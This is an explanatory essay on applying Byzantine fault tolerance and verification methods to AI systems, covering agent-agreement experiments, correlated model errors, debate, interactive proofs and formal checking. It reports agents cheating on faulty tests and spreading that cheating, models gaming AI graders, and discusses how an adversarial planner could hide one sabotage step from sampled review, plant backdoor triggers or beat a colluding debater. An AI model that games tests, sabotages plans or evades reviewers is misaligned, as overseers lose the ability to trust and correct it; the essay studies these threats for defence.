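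Their design requires three pieces of protected hardware in each replica: a co-processor that signs messages without revealing its private key, read-only memory for the recovery program and the other replicas' public keys, and a timer that an intruder can't change remotely. Earlier proactive systems assumed that a replica's entire program was in read-only memory, which is harder to arrange.

The new limit also depends on timing, unlike PBFT's original guarantee that late messages can't cause wrong answers. An attacker who floods the network can slow recoveries and gain time to corrupt more replicas. Castro and Liskov consider some limit of this kind unavoidable, because too many faulty replicas might throw away the service's data before any recover. Their replicas time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. The administrator can then stop accepting requests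 and finish the recovery over a private network.

Recovery can repair a replica's data but can't make stolen data secret again, so an authority that ran its signing service on PBFT would still need to split the key and refresh the shares.

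## Language-model agents in Byzantine agreement experiments

PBFT's honest replicas run deterministic programs, so they get identical results from the same requests. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a similar arrangement for AI systems, which can give wrong or harmful answers even if nobody has tampered with them. They treat a misbehaving AI module as a Byzantine replica. To tolerate f misbehaving modules, an operator would give the same input to 3f + 1 modules and act only on an output that at least 2f + 1 of them support.

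One of their examples is a self-driving car with five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to continue, while the fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car drives on, which is right if the fifth module is faulty, but the vote would go the same way if the other four were wrong. PBFT avoids this problem because its replicas vote only on the order of requests, and any order works if they all use it. The car's modules vote on a fact, so they have to agree on the correct answer.

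In PBFT, one replica makes a proposal and the others accept or reject it. Jo and Park (2025) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that language-model agents voting this way may approve a mediocre answer when another agent has a better one. In their alternative, some agents answer in parallel and others score every answer. The system combines the scores using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which a dishonest minority can't move far.

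Honest language models often give different answers to the same question, so they may have to settle on one before a vote can succeed. Several research groups have tested whether they can agree on an answer.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had language-model agents play a simple game. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 but has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, and fails if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid agreement if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

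Without traitors, a short program could succeed every time by having each agent adopt the lowest number from the first round and vote to stop. The language models' prompt did not include this rule, only instructions to look at what most agents were proposing and choose a number that would help the group agree. Of 600 runs without traitors, 41.6% reached valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four.

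Some prompts warned the agents that the network might contain traitors. With Qwen3-14B, this warning alone reduced valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%, and the agents took about twice as long to converge.

Berdoz and his co-authors then added between one and four real traitors to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each setting 25 times. Even one traitor sharply reduced the success rate. Failed runs mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped with an invalid result.

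The design of the game partly explains this pattern. The traitors were told to prevent agreement, and they could vote against stopping. With four traitors among twelve agents, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop in the same round. Because the traitors were not told to promote a number of their own, the experiment gives little evidence about how easily a traitor could steer the group towards a bad answer. The traitors were also weaker than those in the Byzantine generals problem because they had to send everyone the same message.

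### Trimming the extremes

Anand and Pappas used 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and the agents often failed to agree without a filter. The 3f + 1 bound would have allowed up to seven traitors. In one set of ten runs per setting, the unfiltered agents agreed seven times with no traitors, once with two and three times with four. The higher count with four traitors than with two shows how noisy ten runs are, but agreement also generally declined as traitors were added in the main experiment, which had 30 runs per setting. Giving the agents 30 rounds instead of ten didn't reliably help.

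The filter that rescued them is ordinary code that removes the f lowest and f highest proposals before an agent sees the rest. Suppose there are seven agents and f = 2. If the honest agents propose 18, 22, 25, 27 and 31, and the traitors propose 1 and 49, the filter leaves 22, 25 and 27. Whatever two traitors propose, the remaining numbers stay within the honest range, because any traitor's number below all the honest ones would be among the two lowest, and any above them all would be among the two highest.

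In the main experiment, f was the true number of traitors. An operator won't usually know that number, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter that always removed six numbers from each end:

| Traitors | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Besides excluding liars, the filter narrows the range honest agents choose from, which helps them converge even when there are no liars, as the first row shows.

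Traitors can still evade the filter by staying within the honest range. In the example, they could propose 24 and 26, which would both survive, and then change their proposals every round to keep the others from settling. After filtering, the classical algorithm computes each agent's next number by a fixed rule, which guarantees convergence even against this attacker if n ≥ 3f + 1. The language models chose their own next numbers, so that guarantee doesn't cover them.

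Both experiments used small models, far behind the best of 2026, and stronger models might agree much more often.

Outliers are also easier to discard among numbers than among written arguments. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that judge claims and give written reasons. Simulated attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents but corrupted the reasoning. The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a point, with similar meanings close together, and rejected answers far from the centre. Honest answers were often further from the centre than the attackers' answers, and 90% of the attacks designed to evade the filter got through. Comparing the wording directly caught 38–80% of attacks while wrongly rejecting 5% of honest answers, whereas the first method caught 0–8% of attacks. A stricter output format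 reduced the spread of honest answers about twentyfold, which made the attacks easier to distinguish.

### Questions with a right answer

An agent in the number game can't be wrong about which number to choose. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested agents on mathematics and common-sense questions, where they can agree on a wrong answer. Their protocol works as follows:

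1. Each agent answers the question and sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores its own answer and every answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the senders claim.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number F, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, and the process repeats for six rounds.

The hardest test had four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries that gave wrong answers to competition problems and reported complete confidence. After the discussion, the majority of the honest agents was right 93.3% of the time. With an older method that relied on the agents' reported confidence, the majority was right 10% of the time.

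Three traitors among seven agents exceed the 3f + 1 limit, but the honest agents' result doesn't contradict the theorem. A loyal general can't work out the commander's order alone, whereas an honest agent may be able to solve a mathematics problem alone. Agents that all find the right answer agree without exchanging a message. The four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion, which lowered their accuracy from 100% to about 93%.

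In a test with small open models and one adversary among seven agents, the weaker honest agents improved more, from about 43% to between 55% and 60% on a mathematics benchmark, while the stronger ones improved from 68% to about 71%. The method depends on how well the agents score answers, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. They tested only one type of attack, and their adversaries didn't adapt their arguments to persuade other agents.

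### When every member fails at once

The 3f + 1 bound protects a group only if at most f members fail. Copies of one model, like identical replicas, can all fail on the same input, which breaks this limit. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a single design flaw can void the guarantee, and recommend modules with different designs and training data. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup.

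Different designs can still share mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1986 experiment on N-version programming in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. All the programs were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if failures were independent.

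About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when rounding matters. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper's conclusion was limited to one small program and didn't rule out N-version programming, but it showed that designers can't calculate the method's reliability by assuming that versions fail independently.

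Language models share even more than programmers who attended similar courses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

**k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).**

Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The test counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable.

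Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those 17. Under the 3f + 1 rule, a group of 67 could tolerate at most 22 faulty members. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on ten of the questions.

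Mixing models does help somewhat. In one of Chen's tests, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar quality. But Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not prevent many shared mistakes. If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, the fraction that both accept is

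**p² + ρp(1 − p).**

With p = 20%, this is 4% for independent errors, about 10% for a correlation of 0.36 and about 8% for 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured those average correlations within and between model families, respectively, using one way of reading the models' internal states. Actual false agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with another way of reading the internal states, it was slightly higher between families. Making each model more accurate would usually help more than choosing a different supplier.

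Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

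An operator could require unanimity for dangerous actions, as deVadoss and Artzt suggest. In the car example, the one module that detected a person could then keep the car from driving on. But a faulty module that mistakes plastic bags for people could also stop the car needlessly, and unanimity doesn't protect against a mistake that all the modules make.

### Cheating that spreads

Members of a group can also fail together because they learn from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

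Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents gave no warnings, 30% of the remaining 191 were cheating by the end, or about 57 per network. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A fault bound of f = 1 would have been correct at the start but far too low a few rounds later.

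Here, reading a teammate's work was enough to change an agent's behaviour, whereas in adaptive corruption an outside attacker breaks into one machine after another, within a fixed limit. Most agreement protocols require members to read one another's messages. Collecting every agent's answer before showing it the others' would prevent this influence on a first vote, but not mistakes the agents already share.

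Restarting agents may also help, much as rebooting helps a replica. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an operator can't assume that a model that resists cheating in one setting will do so in another.

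## Reviewing an AI's plan with and without a specification

People may still have to review an answer from a group of agents before anyone acts on it, however the group reached it. Suppose an AI system has written a 200-step plan for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system, and the reviewers have time to check 20 steps. Assume for now that they recognise every bad step they check.

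If the planner is fallible and gets each step wrong with a 5% chance, independently of the others, a random check finds at least one error with probability

**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.**

Such a plan contains ten errors on average and the check finds one of them, so the check is mainly a warning to go through the remaining steps. An adversarial planner can put all the harm in a single step, such as one that copies the records to an outside server. The reviewers then have a 20 in 200, or 10%, chance of finding it. If the planner can predict which steps they will check, perhaps because they always start at the beginning, it can put the harm in a different step and they will never find it.

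| Planner | Chance of finding a bad step with 20 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errs on 5% of steps at random | 64% | 45 |
| Needs three bad steps for its attack | 27% | 107 |
| Needs one bad step | 10% | 180 |
| Needs one bad step and predicts the sample | 0% | All 200 |

A check that finds nothing is also much weaker evidence when the planner is adversarial. If the planner is only fallible, finding no errors in 20 steps makes an error rate above 14% unlikely. But a reviewer who put the chance of one planted step at 10% before the same check should still put it at about 9% afterwards.

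### A fallible planner isn't semi-honest

An adversarial planner can be compared to a malicious party, but a fallible planner is more like a randomly malfunctioning processor than a semi-honest party. Semi-honest parties make no errors and only try to learn other parties' secrets, whereas a fallible planner makes errors and may have no interest in anyone's secrets. Semi-honest security therefore doesn't help against mistakes. If Ben adds up his column wrongly in the salary protocol, everybody gets the wrong total. Lamport and his co-authors discussed randomly malfunctioning processors, for which a weak signature scheme was good enough.

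An AI system could still resemble a semi-honest party. The hospital's planner might write a flawless plan but leak what it had read about the patients. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies this kind of problem in debates between AI models before a judge. Debaters who are honest and keep to the task can still disclose information through the transcript, and checking whether their statements are true wouldn't reveal the leak.

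The 64% figure is probably too high even for a planner that isn't trying to deceive, because its errors may not be random. Developers train models on graders' judgements, which can remove the errors graders notice and leave the rest. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression. But if a planner's remaining errors are mostly ones that look right to reviewers, checking more steps won't help much.

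### What each technique has to know

The techniques that protect cryptographic protocols depend on specifications that reviewers of an AI's plan may not have. Some techniques need a specification of honest behaviour, which determines what an honest party would send at every step. Others need only a specification of correct outcomes, which is a test of the result regardless of how it was produced.

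| Technique | What it needs | Difficulty with a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge compiler | A specification of honest behaviour | No rule determines the next step a good planner would write |
| Interactive proof | A specification of correct outcomes | "A good plan" rarely has a mathematical definition |
| Random sampling | A reliable test for each item | A step can look right alone and be wrong in combination with others |
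| Voting | Comparable answers | Two good plans may have few steps in common |
| Deterrence | Recognisable cheating, and a penalty that matters to the planner | Sabotage can look like a mistake, and an AI system may have nothing to lose |

Running a model is a well-defined computation, so a company could use the compiler to prove that a particular model wrote a plan without revealing the model's weights. Even with that proof, the reviewers wouldn't know whether the plan was any good.

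deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge the difficulty with voting. They suggest reducing the modules' outputs to a common set of options, such as labels or high-level commands. This works for "brake" and "continue" but would discard most of the content of a 200-step plan.

Deterrence looks weak here even if an AI system cares about a penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, the loss from being caught has to be more than nine times the gain from an undetected attack to deter it. The reviewers would also have to distinguish a planted step from an honest mistake, or they would punish planners for honest mistakes too.

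### Checking an answer without repeating the work

An interactive proof lets a verifier with little computing power check the answer of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. A true claim always passes, and a false one almost always fails. Suppose the prover has added up f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 1, 3, 4 and 10, so the total is 18, or 7 modulo 11. The verifier can check this total as follows:

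1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, the line 5 + 8x. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 modulo 11. They are 5 and 13, so they do.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 6. The line's value there is 53, or 9 modulo 11. The prover now sends f(6, y), which is 2 + 5y modulo 11, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and computes f(6, 4) itself. It gets 121, and the prover's line gives 22. Both are 0 modulo 11, so the verifier accepts.

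If the prover had claimed a total of 8, it would have had to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false line has at most a 1 in 11 chance of matching the true one at the random x. If they don't match, the prover has to send another false line in step 2, which again has at most a 1 in 11 chance of going undetected. The prover's overall chance of success is therefore at most 2 in 11, and it becomes negligible with a large prime. A function like this with 30 variables has about a billion cases to add up, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and computes f once.

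Adi Shamir used this kind of protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. This means that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes exponentially long. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found the answer.

The method relies on evaluating f at inputs like 6 and 4, although the original sum uses only 0 and 1. This is possible when f is a formula, but not when f is a human judgement. A reviewer can say whether a step is safe if the backup exists (x = 1) or doesn't (x = 0), but x = 6 doesn't correspond to any situation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical results assume a mathematically defined computation, so they don't cover tasks that consult an "oracle", a black box such as a human expert or the web.

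### Mathematics with a machine to check it

Formal mathematics is the most favourable case for reviewers. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. The kernel rejects an invalid step whether the error is deliberate or accidental, so an adversarial author gains very little over a fallible one unless the kernel has a bug.

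On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, and it withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error before publication.

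Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and Xena gives a version that accidentally allows zeros, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only *some* exponent above 2 instead of every one, Lean would accept Fermat's own proof for the exponent 4.

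Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For instance, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the code passed could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

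Reading a formal statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom formally verified the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to process it.

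The kernel could also be wrong. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that several bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and in other programs that check its proofs. Some people worried that AI agents might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner hadn't seen any agent try this unless asked to. He created a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

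### Proposals that experts can't agree on

A research proposal is much more like the hospital's plan, since no program can check whether it is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

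Before these discussions, one researcher's preference matched those of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, but only for judgements the researchers were very confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues chose 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but only at its highest reasoning effort, and at low effort it agreed 48% of the time. The other models did no better than chance.

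Some of the models' mistakes had simple causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The comparison between people and models isn't entirely fair, because the models had nobody to discuss the proposals with. Replying to readers of the online post about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be more accurate to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The test also measures only agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% doesn't show how often the researchers were right.

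Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had AI models design a series of experiments for eight machine-learning problems and scored the models on the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computation and at about a thirtieth of the typical cost of an expert's attempt. Sherburn's reviewers could rely on a measurement, whereas those in *TASTE* had only their opinions. This may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also used different models and tasks.

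Unreliable judgement also weakens sampling. If the hospital's reviewers recognise only half of the bad steps they check, their chance of catching a fallible planner falls from 64% to 40%, and their chance of finding one planted step falls from 10% to 5%. And if reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good steps, they would find fault with a perfect plan 64% of the time.

### A second AI to point out the flaw

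In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two AI models debate in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a plan if one of the debaters can point to it. Suppose Alice, the planner, states what condition the hospital's records will be in after each of the 200 steps. Bob believes that the plan goes wrong somewhere:

1. Bob looks at Alice's description of the records after step 100. If he accepts it, the error must be in the second half. If he rejects it, the error must be in the first.
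2. They repeat this with the half that contains the error, then with half of that, and so on.
3. After at most eight rounds, only one step is left. Bob accepts Alice's description of the records before it but not the one after it, and the judge checks that step.

The judge is certain to see a planted bad step this way, whereas checking 20 steps at random gave a 10% chance. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem. Their result, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgement.

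As Chen and colleagues point out, the debaters must have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them must be truthful. The original proposal noted that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Using two copies of one model makes their abilities equal, but Bob may then miss the same errors as Alice. If they both want the sabotage to succeed, he can accept the bad step.

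Unlimited computing power is also an unrealistic assumption. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the honest debater can always win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Polynomial time means that the work stays manageable as the problem grows. In the hospital example, Bob only has to work through the plan once to find where Alice's description goes wrong.

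These protocols need a procedure that leads to a good plan, with steps small enough for people to judge, but they don't need a mathematical definition of a good plan. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors relate their work to process-based feedback, in which people supervise an AI system's reasoning as well as its conclusions. If nobody can write down such a procedure for the hospital's plan, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

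### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing which part of her argument contains the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob runs a quick test and knows that she is wrong, but finding a factor could take him longer than the age of the universe. If he has to choose one range to dispute, he will probably choose one where she is right. A dishonest debater can therefore win by turning an easy question into hard ones.

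*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task so that he doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each of these is true.
3. Alice picks one of his estimates and claims that it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can check.

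If the number has one factor somewhere in the ten ranges, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of having none. These estimates fit what he knows, since he doesn't know where the factor is. Unless Alice can find the factor herself, she can't reliably tell which estimate is too high. An honest debater can therefore win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

The theorem assumes that the argument is "stable", which roughly means that small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. The claim that all 200 steps of a plan are safe can be far from stable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the whole plan has an 82% chance, but at 99% per step this falls to 13%. Bob's estimates would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, and few people or models can judge the steps of a plan that precisely.

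### One prover and a plan with some slack

Chen and colleagues wanted to replace debate with a single prover, which would remove the need for a truthful opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that this is impossible for some computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore look at "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers, ε, is wrong. In simplified form, their protocol has three steps:

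1. The prover lists every question that the computation asks the reviewers, with the answers it expects, and commits to the list.
2. It gives an interactive proof that the computation produces the claimed result from these answers. This part is ordinary mathematics, so it doesn't require any human judgement.
3. The verifier picks a few entries at random and puts those questions to the reviewers.

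Suppose a computation depends on the answers to 200 questions, and its result stays the same if up to 20 of them are wrong, so that ε is 10%. A cheating prover then needs at least 21 false answers to change the result. If reviewers check 20 answers at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the false ones, compared with 10% if the prover had planted only one. In the most efficient version of the protocol, the number of questions the reviewers must answer grows in proportion to 1/ε. If one wrong answer in 200 can change the result, sampling doesn't reduce the reviewers' work.

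Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question, or asking it in different words, and taking the majority answer. The hospital could require three separate checks that the copied records are complete before anybody deletes the originals, so a saboteur would have to corrupt all three. These checks don't help with a step that sends the records to an outsider, since no later step can make them secret again.

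The paper's other protocol needs only one question and works when the oracle behaves like the polynomial in the earlier example. A database can be converted into such an oracle by a standard method that extends its entries to a polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on the whole database, so somebody the verifier trusts has to compute it. Nobody knows how to convert a reviewer's judgement in the same way.

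### Why inspecting the model isn't enough

Inspecting a planner once to establish that it is trustworthy may not be a safe substitute for checking each of its plans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that whoever trains a model can defeat this kind of inspection. Its results cover classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, and rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

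The paper's first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature scheme. The altered model checks its input for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Without the secret signing key, a tester with limited computing power can't find even one input on which the two models differ.

Someone who reads the altered model's code might notice the signature check. For certain learning methods that start from randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide the backdoor even from people who can see the model's weights and training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

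The GMW compiler prevents this kind of cheating by having the parties generate random numbers jointly. Training does have a specification of honest behaviour, so a developer could in principle use jointly chosen random numbers and prove that every training step was correct. That would stop this attack, but honest training doesn't guarantee good plans, and the proof would be enormous for a large language model.

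The results of Goldwasser and colleagues rule out a general test that certifies any model as free of backdoors. A planner could write thousands of good plans and then plant a bad step when a particular phrase appears in a request, so reviewers can't conclude from a long record of good work that it isn't adversarial. The results don't show that today's language models have backdoors, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The stronger result, which hides the backdoor from people who can see everything, applies only to specific, much simpler learning methods.

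### How much of a plan can have a specification

Optimists can point out that AI is making specifications much easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers, which few had the time or expertise to do before. The same could happen in other fields. The programmer who migrates the hospital's records could state formally that every old record must appear exactly once in the new system, and an AI model could write the migration code and a proof that it meets this requirement.

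frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar argument about AI safety research. People can delegate a task with an easily checked numerical result even to an AI system they don't trust, because anyone can measure how well it did. This would free researchers to concentrate on questions that are harder to measure. But frmsaul adds that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and that some questions are difficult to put in this form, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

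Sceptics doubt that specifications will keep up. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI and consider it remarkably good at proving theorems. But they are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, and think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Mathematical definitions are unusually precise, yet experts still struggle to check thousands of lines of them. A formal definition of "the hospital can keep treating patients safely during the move" would be much harder to write, and a planner could satisfy a careless version while doing harm.

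A partial specification still helps. Suppose a program can fully check 150 of the hospital's 200 steps. The reviewers can then spend their 20 checks on the other 50, which raises their chance of checking a bad step planted there from 10% to 40%. An adversarial planner would choose one of those 50 steps because the program can't check them, and experts are also likely to disagree most about them. If the reviewers recognise only half of the bad steps they check, their chance of finding the planted step is 20%.
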